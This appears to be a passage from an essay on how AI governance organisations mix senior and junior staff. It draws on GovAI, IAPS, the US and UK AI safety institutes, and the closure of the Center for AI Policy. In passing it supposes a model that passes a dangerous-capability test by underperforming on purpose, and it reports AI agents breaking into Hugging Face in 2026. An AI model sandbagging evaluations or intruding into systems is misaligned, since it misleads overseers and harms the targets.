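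GovAI has a similar mix. In November 2026, its *Team* page listed 60 staff, including seven senior researchers or heads of research and 18 research fellows or research scholars (scholars hold one-year visiting posts). That is about 2.6 juniors for each senior. If each junior took a tenth of a senior person's week, supervision would take about a quarter of the seniors' time. Job titles are a rough guide, though, since a "senior research analyst" might be 28 or 50 years old, and neither list shows who reports to whom.

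At RAND, a large American research organisation, one manager can direct many more people. In a job notice, its Center on AI, Security, and Technology advertised for a senior research lead to run two teams with more than 15 researchers between them. If each researcher needs a tenth of a supervisor's week, 15 researchers would need one and a half full-time supervisors, so the lead must rely on others. If each team has a leader who supervises seven people, each leader would spend 70% of the week on supervision, and the research lead would spend 20% on the two leaders. Together, the three senior people would spend more than half their time supervising. Many of the researchers may be experienced engineers who need much less supervision.

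There is little evidence on the best ratio of senior to junior staff. The MATS interviews contain only impressions, and nobody seems to have measured how the output of AI policy teams changes with the ratio.

When a supervisor has too many juniors, their drafts wait for review. If five trainees each finish a brief every two weeks and she can review only two in that time, the backlog grows by three every two weeks and reaches about 20 after three months. She will probably start approving briefs she has only skimmed. The office still looks productive because everyone is writing, but a mistake is much more likely to reach a committee.

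GovAI had five research managers in November. Research managers usually handle schedules, feedback and the progress of drafts, so that senior researchers can focus on questions that need their expertise. Suppose a manager costs 1.5 times as much as a junior, looks after ten of them and halves the time each takes from a senior person. Each junior then takes 0.15 units of senior time instead of 0.3, but costs 15% more. If another senior person is available to hire, the bar stays at 1.3. If no other senior person is available, the bar falls from 0.3 to 0.15. Research managers are therefore most useful to organisations that have money but can't find senior people, which describes much of the field.

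Short-term trainees add to the supervision load. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the organisation hosted 81 fellows for three months each, though the director's introduction gives the number as 74. That is about 20 fellows at any one time if they are spread evenly over the year. If each fellow takes a tenth of a supervisor's week, they would need the equivalent of two full-time supervisors. GovAI's research team grew from 11 to 17 people that year, so this looks manageable, especially if some supervisors came from outside.

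The same programmes help GovAI fill its more senior posts. In 2025 it gave three former research scholars longer-term jobs as research fellows. One of them, John Halstead, also took over the team that studies how people might misuse AI, and by November 2026 he was director of research. He had run research teams before, so he was not a beginner who rose quickly, but his year as a scholar let GovAI assess him before offering him a permanent job.

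### When the junior knows more than the person in the meeting

Suppose a trainee spends two months studying a test for dangerous abilities in AI models and learns that a model can pass it by underperforming on purpose. A senior official presents the work to a committee chair, who asks whether a company could cheat. She says it would be very difficult, and the trainee is not there to correct her. Nobody has lied, but the chair now trusts the test more than the trainee does.

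This failure is more likely when the senior person comes from outside the field, because she knows the chair but depends on the junior for knowledge of the subject. A simple remedy is to bring the junior to the meeting. The senior person may dislike having a 25-year-old correct her in front of an old colleague, so they should agree beforehand that the junior will answer technical questions.

Some organisations also let junior researchers publish under their own names. Amelia Michael joined GovAI as a research scholar in 2025 and that December was the sole author of a report comparing the cost of building and running data centres in the United Arab Emirates and the United States. It found that total costs were about the same. Because her name is on the report, officials with questions would know whom to contact. RAND has recruited research residents on fixed terms to "contribute to and lead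 research" (*AI Policy Research Resident*). However, a senior colleague's recommendation might get a paper read when a junior researcher's byline would not.

### Splitting the top job

A well-connected head can spend most of the week with officials, donors and journalists if someone else runs the office. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) divides the work among three people, according to IAPS's *The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy Appoints Jenny Marron*. Marron, the executive director, previously served at the White House National Security Council and the State Department. Co-founder Peter Wildeford is responsible for long-term strategy and research priorities, and managing director Zoe Williams oversees daily operations.

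Jennifer Marron is close to the kind of senior hire that the short-timelines argument favours. At the State Department she directed teams that worked on reducing violence and on peace processes (IAPS, *Jennifer Marron*). IAPS hired her in October 2024 as director of policy and engagement and promoted her to lead the organisation by the end of 2025. It could therefore watch her work for some months before the promotion, and a co-founder still oversees its priorities. Someone worried about mission drift would recommend roughly this arrangement, though IAPS does not give that as its reason.

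CSET has divided the work the other way round, with an insider at the top and a senior government recruit in charge of the analysts. Helen Toner had shaped its research agenda since its founding when she became interim executive director in September 2025, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025). CSET now lists her as executive director. Cara LaPointe, the director of analysis, came from the US Navy department, where she had been director of strategic assessment, according to HSToday's *Cara LaPointe Takes on Director of Analysis Role*. An outsider who directs analysis has less control over the organisation's aims than an outside executive director would, but sees more of the junior staff's work.

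A split like IAPS's fails when the executive director becomes a figurehead. If every paper needs her approval and she is out of the office four days a week, staff wait, or they ask the managing director instead, who may give a different answer. Letting the managing director approve papers ends the delays, but the executive director is then endorsing work she hasn't read. Her old colleagues in government would find this out the first time they asked her about a detail. She could avoid this by choosing perhaps three papers a year to know thoroughly and letting the others go out under their authors' names alone.

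Some senior recruits are more useful for work inside the organisation than outside it. Nick Yap, a deputy director at IAPS, spent ten years at the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab as it grew from 2 to 50 staff in 17 countries, according to IAPS's *Nick Yap*. Such experience helps an organisation that is adding juniors quickly, and it keeps its value after an election, unlike a network of officials.

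### Part-time senior advisers

An organisation that can't afford a senior person full time may be able to get one for a day a month. GovAI lists 26 affiliates and adjunct fellows. Most have jobs elsewhere, and one is the director of the Finnish Institute of International Affairs. CSET's advisory board includes Joel Meyer, a former deputy assistant secretary at the Department of Homeland Security.

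One day a month is about 5% of a working year, so it would cost $10,000 at the official's $200,000 salary. The nonprofit might get a few introductions and her comments on a draft or two, but almost no supervision, because supervising one junior takes a tenth of a working week, twice the time she would have.

Advisers also have other loyalties. Meyer now heads Anthropic's business with civilian federal agencies. He may still give CSET excellent advice about the Department of Homeland Security, but an organisation that writes about AI companies should be wary of asking a company's employee which rules to recommend. A long list of advisers is weak evidence of influence, since it doesn't show how much time any of them gives.

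The nonprofit's budget covers one official or four trainees, so it could instead pay for half of the official's time and two trainees. She would produce 1.5 units but lose 0.6 of them to supervision, so the team would produce 0.9 units plus the trainees' output. This beats hiring her full-time, which yields 3 units, if each trainee produces more than 1.05. It beats four unsupervised trainees if supervision helps enough. For example, if a trainee produces 0.5 units alone and 0.8 with supervision, four unsupervised trainees yield 2 units and the mixed team yields 2.5. The full-time official would still be the best choice in that case, unless she can't produce her 3 units without the trainees' knowledge.

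### Fellows whom somebody else supervises

The Horizon Fellowship works around the shortage of senior people in AI governance by relying on those at its host organisations. Its 2027 fellows will train part-time and remotely from January to March, on subjects such as memo writing and how the federal government works. They will look for a host in April and May, with introductions and interview practice from Horizon, and usually start in the summer. Horizon pays them, and the host directs and supervises all of their work, according to Binghamton University's copy of the call for applications.

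If supervision takes no time from people in the field, a fellow has to produce only 1 unit, instead of 1.3, to match a senior hire per donor dollar, and any output is a gain if no senior person is available. The host has to provide the supervision, though, and a busy committee office may be unable to spare a tenth of anyone's week.

Horizon places its junior fellows only in think tanks, not in government. These fellows typically have less than three years' full-time work experience and no doctorate. The next level up usually requires at least three years' experience or a doctorate. For 2027 Horizon has added a level for people with at least 12 years' experience, including in leadership, who are likely to run projects and advise senior decision-makers.

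| Horizon level | Typical experience | Base salary | Output needed to match a senior fellow per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior fellow | Under 3 years | $78,000 | 41% of a senior fellow's |
| Fellow | 3 years or more, or a doctorate | $130,000 | 68% |
| Senior fellow | 12 years or more | from $190,000 | 100% |

The last column is based only on salaries. A senior fellow costs about 1.5 times as much as an ordinary one, so a programme that could fill its places at either level should choose the senior person unless the ordinary fellow would get at least two-thirds as much done.

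Horizon's ordinary fellowship is slow if the window is short. Applications for summer 2027 closed on 30 August 2026, about ten months ahead. The chance that the window is still open after ten months is 76% at T = 3 and 57% at T = 1.5. Horizon also runs an AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which places people in executive branch offices as soon as possible. According to Opportunity Desk, it is for people who can contribute "from day one". One track is for people with roughly two to six years' experience or more, and the other is for those with 10 to 15 or more. Both tracks of the faster programme ask for experience, which gives some support to the argument for senior hiring, although people with three years' experience can apply.

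A funder that places fellows this way gives up control over what they work on. A Horizon representative told The Chronicle of Philanthropy, in *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, that the fellow and the host decide. The examples in that interview were auditing AI tools for equity, technology infrastructure in Africa and biotechnology research in Russia. A donor who cares only about catastrophic risk would be paying for some work on other subjects in order to support people who may later hold useful posts.

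A fellow may know more about AI than everyone above her, and her manager could still steer her into general computing work, as participants in the federal hiring roundtable warned. A senior fellow is better placed to object. Organisations can also mix levels within a cohort. IAPS's *2025 AI Policy Fellows* includes both a doctoral student and Oliver Ritchie, a senior fellow who had led a team at the British Treasury. In a group like that, the student can ask Ritchie how a finance ministry makes decisions without taking up a manager's time.

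### A technical head and an administrator

Few people can both design a test of an advanced AI model and get a government department to hire the staff to run it. The US AI Safety Institute divided these jobs among several people in 2024. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named the director and the chief technology officer in February and five more leaders in April.

| Leader | Job at the institute | Previous or main job |
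|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director | Special assistant to the president for economic policy |
| Elham Tabassi | Chief technology officer | Chief AI adviser at NIST, the parent agency |
| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety | Founder of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit |
| Mara Campbell | Acting chief operating officer and chief of staff | Deputy chief operating officer of another Commerce agency |
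| Adam Russell | Chief vision officer | Head of an AI division at the University of Southern California |
| Rob Reich | Senior adviser | Professor of political science at Stanford |
| Mark Latonero | Head of international engagement | Deputy director of the White House's National AI Initiative Office |

The clearest pairing is Christiano and Campbell. Christiano had run OpenAI's language model alignment team, and at the institute he was to design and conduct tests of advanced models, mainly for abilities relevant to national security. His official biography mentions no earlier government post. Campbell, a lawyer, had managed the internal operations of a 300-person agency and run projects such as its Covid response, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Campbell was to coordinate the institute's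 staff and decisions.

Akin's *Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Leadership at U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024) describes Kelly's task as managing the institute and dealing with NIST, the Commerce Department and other agencies, while Tabassi led technical programmes. If one of Christiano's tests had shown that a new model could help someone build a weapon, Campbell would have made sure the right people saw the result, and Kelly could have taken it to the agencies able to respond. Latonero would have dealt with foreign governments and Reich with civil society groups.

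Four of the seven came straight from other federal jobs, and Russell had worked in government for more than a decade. So the institute recruited mostly people who already knew how government works and obtained the rarest technical knowledge separately. It mixed staff by expertise instead of age, and the Washington nonprofit could do the same on a small scale by pairing the official with one strong technical researcher.

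Such a pair can fail because neither person can check the other's work. If Christiano had asked for ten more engineers, Campbell might not have known whether the tests needed them, and Christiano might not have known whether a six-month delay in hiring was required by law or just habit. A director has to settle these disputes, and the institute's turnover of directors showed that the job can be insecure.

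A director and a chief research officer jointly lead Britain's AI Security Institute. *Director AISI*, a job advertisement from June 2026, describes them as "equal co-leaders" of about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical. The research officer leads on science, while the director leads on policy, national security and operations. The director needs a strong understanding of AI or a proven ability to learn technical subjects quickly at a senior level.

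Equal co-leaders can block each other. Suppose the research officer wants to publish a finding about a dangerous ability and the director thinks it would help attackers. With no one above them inside the institute, the disagreement goes to the ministry, which knows less about the finding than either of them. The advertised roles share responsibility for strategy, so the arrangement depends heavily on whether they work well together.

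Senior people at the institute have also had competing duties. The AI Security Institute's *About* page lists Jade Leung as both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. The second job gives the institute direct access to the prime minister but leaves Leung less time for the technical staff.

The director's post has changed hands twice. Oliver Ilott, the founding director, moved to a more senior job in the ministry, and Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, became interim director, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. In August 2026 Beaumont returned to GCHQ and Henry de Zoete, a government adviser and technology entrepreneur who had helped set up the institute, replaced him, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). The advertisement had asked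 for a commitment of at least three years, as a non-binding expectation.

UKTN also reports that Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer. Burnikell is a career civil servant who had worked on Covid, supply chains and housing for Ukrainian refugees. His government biography, *Nate Burnikell*, records that he was head of safety in the taskforce that preceded the institute and later led the institute's technical research and evaluation teams. He had therefore spent about three years learning the subject inside the organisation before joining its top team, and was there through both changes of director.

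## What did funders and organisations choose between 2022 and 2026?

Burnikell could spend three years learning about AI on the job because the British government paid for the institute. Most AI governance nonprofits depend on a few donors, who decide whether a team lasts long enough for its senior people to learn about AI and its junior people to learn about politics.

Whether mixed staffing won over these years depends on whether winning means that the organisations using it received most of the money, outlasted the others, or got more of what they wanted into law. An organisation can succeed by one measure and fail by another, since it can improve a bill and still close for lack of funds.

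### What employers wanted in 2023

In 2022, the debate was mostly about whether recruiting students still made sense. In 2023, interviews with a small number of people hiring at research organisations, think tanks and AI companies gave an early picture of what employers needed. All of them wanted people who could do policy development, which means working out exactly what a government or company should do. Opportunities to get policies adopted had become more frequent, and few people could use them. The work requires judging whether a policy would do good overall and knowing which office would carry it out, and how.

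The former deputy assistant secretary has the second skill, and a well-read trainee may have some of the first. The employers considered experience in or near the relevant institution very helpful but not strictly necessary. They thought junior researchers knew too few facts about how governments make policy and spent too much effort learning who was doing what in AI governance, which they could pick up easily. Yet career-changers interviewed in 2026 described employers who tested for familiarity with the field.

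### 80,000 Hours shortens its horizon

In 2025, 80,000 Hours shifted its effort towards helping people work on AGI. It considered AGI by 2030 plausible and wanted to use the time before laws and norms were settled. It raised the bar for listing jobs unrelated to AGI on its job board and planned little or no new research on careers unrelated to AI. It also planned to do more headhunting, approaching promising people about particular jobs.

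Headhunting suits experienced people because recruiters can search their work records. But 80,000 Hours did not say it would favour experienced people, and it went ahead with publishing its general career guide as a book. It suggested that other organisations consider work that produces results sooner. That advice favours whoever becomes useful first, which could be a trainee if the job is writing technical briefs.

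One commenter objected that if transformative AI is five years away, people who have spent their careers on nuclear risk should be doing their best work now, whether or not they believe the forecast. 80,000 Hours agreed that such work remained important, and hoped to help people in those fields see how short timelines affected it. The commenter's objection also applies to senior hiring.

The objection matters for the nonprofit if the official would otherwise do a useful job elsewhere. Suppose she would be 2.5 times as productive at the nonprofit as a trainee, which is above the threshold of 1.8 at T = 3. If her other job would do as much good as 0.8 trainees, hiring her adds only 1.7 trainees' worth of work, which is below the threshold. This assumes that the trainee would otherwise have done nothing comparable.

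### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) came close to testing the argument for senior hiring. It lobbied Congress for binding safety laws, including mandatory audits of the most advanced AI systems. Its launch announcement lists Thomas Larsen as chief executive, Jason Green-Lowe as legislative director and Jakub Kraus as chief operating officer. CAIP had initial funding from Lightspeed Grants and private donors, and was looking for a policy analyst and a communications director.

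The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) started without any senior people. In June 2023 its team was four volunteers with no political experience, according to a May 2025 appeal for donations by Green-Lowe, who had by then become executive director. CAIP made its first professional hires in the winter of 2023–24, and much of the original team left soon afterwards.

Larsen, a founder of CAIP, left in spring 2024. As Green-Lowe understood it, Larsen had found political change harder than he expected and wanted to do research and forecasting instead. He also doubted that CAIP could become powerful enough in the short time he thought remained before superintelligence, so short timelines were one of his reasons for giving up this kind of lobbying.

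CAIP then recruited in Washington, advertising for a government relations director with at least five years' professional experience, two of them on Capitol Hill, and a sincere desire to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. According to Green-Lowe, the three people on the government relations team each had at least a decade of experience on Capitol Hill. Brian Waldrip had been legislative director for a Republican congressman, and Kate Forscey had advised a Democratic congresswoman from Silicon Valley on technology. Mark Reddish had mainly managed government affairs for a trade association of emergency services, so Green-Lowe seems to be counting years spent lobbying Congress as well as working there. The communications director, Marc Ross, had over 30 years' experience.

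The rest of the team included people with backgrounds in AI safety, among them Kraus, a researcher with four years' experience after his computer science degree, and a research fellow from two AI safety organisations. Green-Lowe said that philosophers and computer scientists were the most likely to have a record of supporting AI safety and among the least likely to know how to operate in Congress. He wanted the staff who knew AI safety and the staff who knew Congress to teach each other, and he reported good progress, though neither skill could be learned quickly. The team was mixed, with more senior people than usual.

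Finding these people was harder than raising the money to pay them. In 2024, Green-Lowe spent about 80 hours on each hire and about one hour raising the money for that person's salary for a year. Paying a recruitment firm 20% of the salary would have required another 12 minutes of fundraising and could have saved him much of the 80 hours. He later recommended such firms, but in 2024 he wrote the work tests and did the first phone interviews himself. He also tried offering lower salaries, which attracted candidates with "serious and obvious problems".

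The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) reached its full size of ten in January 2025. It needed at least $1.6 million a year, and about 93% of that went on salaries and health insurance, an average of roughly $149,000 a person. According to its *Support CAIP's Advocacy Work in 2025*, staff were the main cost because CAIP's own experts did the lobbying. The average includes juniors, so the veterans probably cost more, but it suggests that some experienced Washington people will accept much less than the $270,000 a year, including benefits and office costs, assumed for the official. Green-Lowe said the veterans had taken pay cuts because they believed in the mission.

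In under two years, with about six full-time staff on average, CAIP held 406 meetings with congressional staff, or about 35 per person-year. At $160,000 per person-year, that is roughly $4,500 per meeting if all of the organisation's costs are counted, including those of its 20 events and model legislation.

According to Green-Lowe, three congressional offices accepted edits that would have made their bills significantly better for safety, for example by giving a safety office more power. None of the three bills passed. He didn't name the offices because that would have broken Washington norms, so outsiders can't check how important the changes were. CAIP was also the only listed endorser of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which offered $5 million to develop customer checks for laboratories that sell synthetic DNA.

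In 2024, several donors wrote six-figure cheques after half-hour calls. In 2025, funding for the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) fell by more than half, and eight donors or donor organisations that it had approached declined to help. When Green-Lowe published his appeal, CAIP had about $150,000 left, enough to last until the end of May. According to its notice, CAIP ceased most active operations as of June 2025 and laid off most of its staff. To restart, it would need about $150,000 a month for at least six months, or $900,000.

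### Why the donors stopped

The donors don't seem to have explained their decisions publicly. Green-Lowe reported that some had found more promising projects, some no longer thought politics was an effective way to make AI safer, and some had heard from third parties that CAIP wasn't worth funding. None gave him a specific criticism.

One major donor said it tried to estimate how much good a law would do and how close the law had come to passing. By that method, a strict audit law that would do 100 units of good and has a 1% chance of passing is as good as a modest bill that would do 2 units and has a 50% chance. Green-Lowe thought the method should have favoured CAIP, whose proposals were unlikely to pass but would do a lot of good if they did. A donor who put the chance at 0.1% rather than 1% would reach the opposite conclusion, and nobody can estimate such small chances precisely.

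A commenter on the appeal pointed out that donors usually have private information and good reasons not to publish criticism, so an organisation that every major donor has turned down is probably worse than it looks from outside. That is a fair warning, but eight refusals are much weaker evidence if several donors relied on the same third party.

Later that year, a former CAIP employee talked to people familiar with the funders and concluded that CAIP's own mistakes had contributed more to its closure than he had thought. It had hired too quickly, put people in the wrong jobs and lacked technical expertise. Staff disagreed about strategy, and two founding members left early. Nobody he spoke to thought CAIP had done more harm than good.

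He also found that few funders opposed advocacy altogether. They worried that clumsy lobbyists would turn AI safety into a partisan issue, help pass a flawed law that Congress would never repeal, or use up the limited time staffers have for the subject. These worries are a reason to demand experienced leaders, and may explain why a funder could like the idea of senior hiring and still reject most groups that tried it.

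American tax law makes lobbying harder to fund. CAIP was a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that can lobby much more freely than an ordinary charity. Donations to such groups aren't tax-deductible, and many foundations can't give to them. A nonprofit that hires an official to lobby therefore has fewer possible donors than one that hires her to write reports.

Some donors also limited the politics they would support. According to *lukeprog's quick takes*, Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's grants, had indicated that it wasn't the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. The boundaries were unclear, and Open Philanthropy regularly recommended such projects to other donors. Good Ventures later became willing to consider more of them case by case. There is no evidence that these limits affected CAIP, which worked with both parties, but they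 could affect a nonprofit whose best candidate is a former Republican official, at the time when her contacts are most valuable.

Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, had a more basic reason for preferring other grants. It was unsure which risks from AI were worst, when they might arrive and what would reduce them, so it spent most of its money in this area on developing talent and on basic research instead of on advocacy for particular measures. Training people makes sense for a funder that doesn't yet know which measures to back, because a trainee can work on whatever turns out to matter, while an official hired for her contacts on one committee is useful mainly if that committee matters. The case for waiting to choose weakens as timelines shorten, because the funder may not learn enough in time.

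### How much one closure proves

CAIP's closure is weak evidence about senior hiring. Suppose a group like CAIP has a 40% chance of closing within two years if senior hiring works and a 60% chance if it doesn't. Someone who started out undecided should lower their confidence that it works from 50% to 40%. Even that drop may be too large, because the closure followed a founder's departure, a change of opinion among donors and several management mistakes, any of which could also close an organisation full of trainees.

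The team also had little time to show results. It was complete for only about five months, less than the six-month ramp-up assumed for the official. Legislation takes much longer. Green-Lowe estimated that a bill introduced in May 2025 with massive support might produce working regulations by October 2027, after Congress passed it and an agency hired staff and wrote the rules. Donors deciding on grants in early 2025 therefore could not have judged CAIP by its effect on AI companies.

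Other advocacy groups with experienced staff outlasted CAIP. Americans for Responsible Innovation built the largest team of its kind, combining people from traditional policymaking with its own researchers, and received a large grant on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. So Open Philanthropy, which had declined to fund CAIP, did not object to experienced advocates as such. Mark Beall, who had more than a decade of experience at the Defense Department, led the AI Policy Network's lobbying, but the group was still looking for money a few months after CAIP closed.

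The closure shows that an organisation can run out of money before the window closes, a risk the formula leaves out. Its staff's work there ends when the money runs out or the window closes, whichever comes first. If the window stays open for three years on average and the organisation lasts two, the combined risks give an effective T of 1.2 years. With the usual cost ratio and gap in ramp-up time, the bar for the official falls from 1.8 to 0.9. This calculation applies to the organisation's own results. The field loses less, because staff take their skills to other jobs.

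An organisation with short-term funding should therefore prefer people who are useful at once, but those people are the least likely to join it. Green-Lowe found that experienced advocates often had families and mortgages and were wary of new organisations without a guaranteed budget, while students and idealists would accept a six-month or twelve-month grant. He asked donors for generous commitments over several years, which would make it easier to hire experienced people and give trainees time to mature.

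CAIP had also been preparing for a crisis. Green-Lowe expected Congress to act after a "warning shot", an AI disaster large enough to change politics, and wanted lawmakers to have a bill and familiar advisers when it came. In July 2026, 13 months after the closure, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By then, most of the people CAIP had trained to respond no longer worked there. We don't know whether CAIP would have achieved anything after the incident, which was far smaller than the September 11 attacks or the 2008 financial crisis, Green-Lowe's examples of events that had made unlikely laws possible.

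### Counting researchers and advocates

Green-Lowe blamed the funders for his organisation's closure. He also argued in *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a 2025 series of seven posts, that the field employed too many researchers and too few advocates, partly because its grantmakers were mostly researchers themselves.

For the first claim, he used the websites and LinkedIn pages of American organisations to count 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates in AI governance, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. He left out his own ten staff, who were about to lose their jobs. Counting all ten as advocates would lower the ratio to 3.1. He estimated that allowing for the advocacy that researchers do would bring it down to almost three.

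He did not publish the list, for privacy reasons, but offered to show it to people who had a good reason to see it. Others have kept using the number. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* repeated it in 2026, a year after the count, and by then CAIP had closed.

He argues against the ratio by comparing researchers to surveyors. A surveyor who works for 1,000 builders makes all of them more efficient, but two people building houses by themselves shouldn't spend half their time surveying. Researchers similarly help by making advocates more effective, so a field with fewer than 60 advocates gets little from its two-hundredth researcher. The comparison leaves out that research also helps find out whether a proposed law would help. If that is still uncertain, more advocates could make things worse.

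The ratio also does not directly measure seniority. A former ambassador at a think tank counts as a researcher, and a 23-year-old who organises volunteers counts as an advocate. Green-Lowe wanted to recruit experienced people through headhunters, train new advocates, and move researchers into advocacy even if they needed several months to learn. He was arguing for political skill, and he expected much of it to come from training.

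His second count covered the people who evaluate AI safety grants at five funders: the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, Macroscopic Ventures, Longview Philanthropy and Open Philanthropy. He classed someone as a political expert only if they had several years' full-time work in politics or government, including some experience of persuading people to adopt a position. Research at a Washington think tank didn't count.

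He counted one clear political expert, five close calls as half an expert each, and ten people with about a year's experience as 15% of an expert each, for a total of 5 (1 + 2.5 + 1.5). For researchers, he counted 15 people with mainly research backgrounds, the five close calls as half each, and three of the ten with about a year's experience as half each, for a total of 19 (15 + 2.5 + 1.5). That is 3.8 researchers per political expert.

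Green-Lowe chose the weights himself, and they matter a great deal, as the table shows.

| Method of counting | Political experts | Researchers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green-Lowe's weights | 5 | 19 | 3.8 |
| A year's experience counts for half | 8.5 | 19 | 2.2 |
| Close calls count fully as political experts | 7.5 | 16.5 | 2.2 |
| A year's experience counts for nothing | 3.5 | 19 | 5.4 |
| Only the clear cases on each side | 1 | 15 | 15 |

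Researchers outnumber political experts in every row, so the general finding is probably right. But the close calls include jobs that Longview hadn't filled yet, and the researchers include a few recent graduates. The count also relied on public profiles and could not include the Survival and Flourishing Fund's anonymous advisers. All five funders saw a draft a week before publication, and several corrected factual errors.

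Green-Lowe thought this imbalance explained why the field funded about three times as much research as advocacy. The preference for research could also have caused the imbalance, since a funder that has decided to pay for research has good reason to hire people who can judge it. Green-Lowe's own organisation had just lost its funding, which gave him a reason to see bias in the decision.

From private conversations, he believed that many of the funders' outside advisers were newcomers, such as first-time congressional fellows, who had few chances to hear powerful people speak candidly and might have seen Congress under only one balance of power. He also believed that funders trusted them partly because they were friends. If he is right, fellowships have given the field junior funding advisers as well as junior staff. Experience may matter more in advising funders than in an ordinary policy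 job, because one bad judgement can affect several organisations.

### Funders look for political experience

Some funders were already hiring. Open Philanthropy hired a governance expert in April 2025, shortly after it finally decided not to fund CAIP. In June, Longview advertised for an AI policy expert. Green-Lowe wanted funders to hire at least five more people, two at Open Philanthropy and one at each of the other three funders. If each of the five had counted as a full expert, the ratio would have fallen from 3.8 to 1.9.

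These posts are a cheap way to use senior people. Suppose an experienced grantmaker costs $270,000 a year and helps allocate $20 million. If her advice makes the grants 2% more effective, the gain is worth $400,000. She can do this without managing juniors or arranging meetings with Congress. Her knowledge of how laws pass is also likely to stay useful longer than her contacts. One grantmaker replied that public complaints about a lack of political experience would make such people harder to recruit.

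### Recruiting in mid-career

Fellowships remained the main route into the field, and they suit people at the start of their careers. Someone with an established job would have to resign and take a large pay cut for a three-month placement with no guaranteed job afterwards. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, offers career transition grants that cover some of the cost, but these grants help only people who have already decided to move. The Horizon fellowship's new senior level suits established professionals better because it comes with a senior salary.

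A 2026 forum post proposed a faster route, in which recruiters would identify accomplished people from their public records and invite them to read for about a week and then attend a weekend workshop. Those who wanted to change careers would receive a grant, and some would be matched with a co-founder or advisers to start an organisation. The writer thought the time was right because the Hugging Face attack had increased interest in AI safety.

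The model was Praxis, an event for champion debaters. Its organisers looked through the past decade's competition results, invited the best people, gave them two days of talks and discussions, and helped those who were interested to apply for jobs. A debating champion may argue brilliantly but lack a former deputy assistant secretary's contacts in Congress, so Praxis is better evidence of how to find talent quickly than of whether senior officials would respond to the same approach.

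The claim that a week's reading and a weekend workshop could teach people enough about AI safety is also optimistic for policy work. At CAIP, experienced lobbyists took time to learn the subject even while working beside people who knew it. A short workshop might be enough for someone who will run an organisation's finances, but an official who has to answer a senator's questions about AI models would need continued help from a technical colleague.

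One commenter accepted that short programmes can inspire people but doubted the rest of the plan. They argued that making the move difficult screens out uncommitted people, although it also excludes committed people with families to support. They added that recruiters wouldn't know before a workshop who shared the field's aims, that learning to see the problem as others in the field do takes longer than learning the facts, and that persuasive newcomers might be very good at convincing everybody to follow the wrong strategy.

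The commenter thought the best argument for the plan was a belief that AI would soon be rapidly improving itself. In that case, the field might reasonably accept long-term damage for short-term gains, but it should do so consciously. This is a way to defend senior hiring without denying the damage. Someone with T = 10 would have to live with a weakened field for years, while someone with T = 1.5 would probably never see most of it.

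The damage from fast recruitment would depend on which jobs people get. The post's writer estimated that between 1,100 and a few thousand people worked on existential risk from AI. If there are 1,100, with a gap of 0.1 from the field's aims on the earlier scale, and workshops bring in 100 people with a gap of 0.6, the average gap rises only to 0.14. But the proposal would make some of the newcomers founders, who choose an organisation's aims and its first staff. Matching the newcomers with existing organisations for a year would be slower but much safer.

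### Did mixed staffing win?

Funders appear to have favoured research and training, but nobody seems to have published a breakdown of grants between senior-led groups and fellowships. The former CAIP employee estimated that direct advocacy received about 2.5% of AI safety spending, or $20 million of roughly $800 million a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1% to 15%. As a rough check, at CAIP's average of $160,000 a person, Green-Lowe's 55.75 advocates would cost $9 million a year and his 202.5 researchers would cost $32 million. Together that is about 5% of the $800 million, so most of the field's money went to things other than American governance staff.

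The former employee also counted more than ten fellowships that trained people for research and none that led directly into advocacy. Most advocates had at least ten years' experience, and promising beginners had few ways in. Much of the field's mix of experience may therefore be spread across organisations, with experienced people in a few small lobbying groups and newcomers in a much larger research sector. A survey of the whole field would then show a healthy mix of ages, even if few juniors had ever watched a veteran handle a difficult committee.

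Job advertisements would be a better guide to what employers want, but there seems to be no count of them by level of experience. The examples differ too much to show a trend. CAIP wanted a lobbyist with at least five years' experience, while Horizon recruited both beginners and veterans. The 80,000 Hours job board would be a good place to start counting, but it would miss people approached privately by employers, who are probably more senior than average.

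GovAI, CSET and IAPS, which all combine senior and junior staff, were still operating in 2026. But they mostly do research, which is easier to fund, so their staffing may have had little to do with their survival. CAIP also had a mixed team, and it closed. Organisations that close often take down their staff pages, so anyone who studies only organisations that still exist will overestimate how well their staffing worked.

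Policy results are the hardest outcomes to attribute to staffing. CAIP's three edits failed because the bills containing them failed, in a Congress that passed very little. The state-level Secure AI Project co-sponsored SB 53, a California law on advanced AI, and worked closely with the sponsors of New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. That is a much better record than CAIP's, but the two groups lobbied different legislatures for different rules. Learning anything about the effect of seniority would require comparing groups that pursued similar bills in the same legislature with more or less senior staff.

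Where mixed staffing was common, organisations may have used it because they couldn't find enough senior people. CAIP's history suggests that both necessity and choice played a part. Its first team had no political experience, and it hired veterans as soon as it had the money, which suggests that it started with volunteers out of necessity. But when money ran short in 2025, Green-Lowe refused to keep only the lobbyists. He argued that two lobbyists covering all 535 members of Congress needed policy, technical, organising and communications staff behind them. When CAIP had tried to do without some of these roles, congressional offices asked whom it represented, and it lost credibility because it had no good answer.

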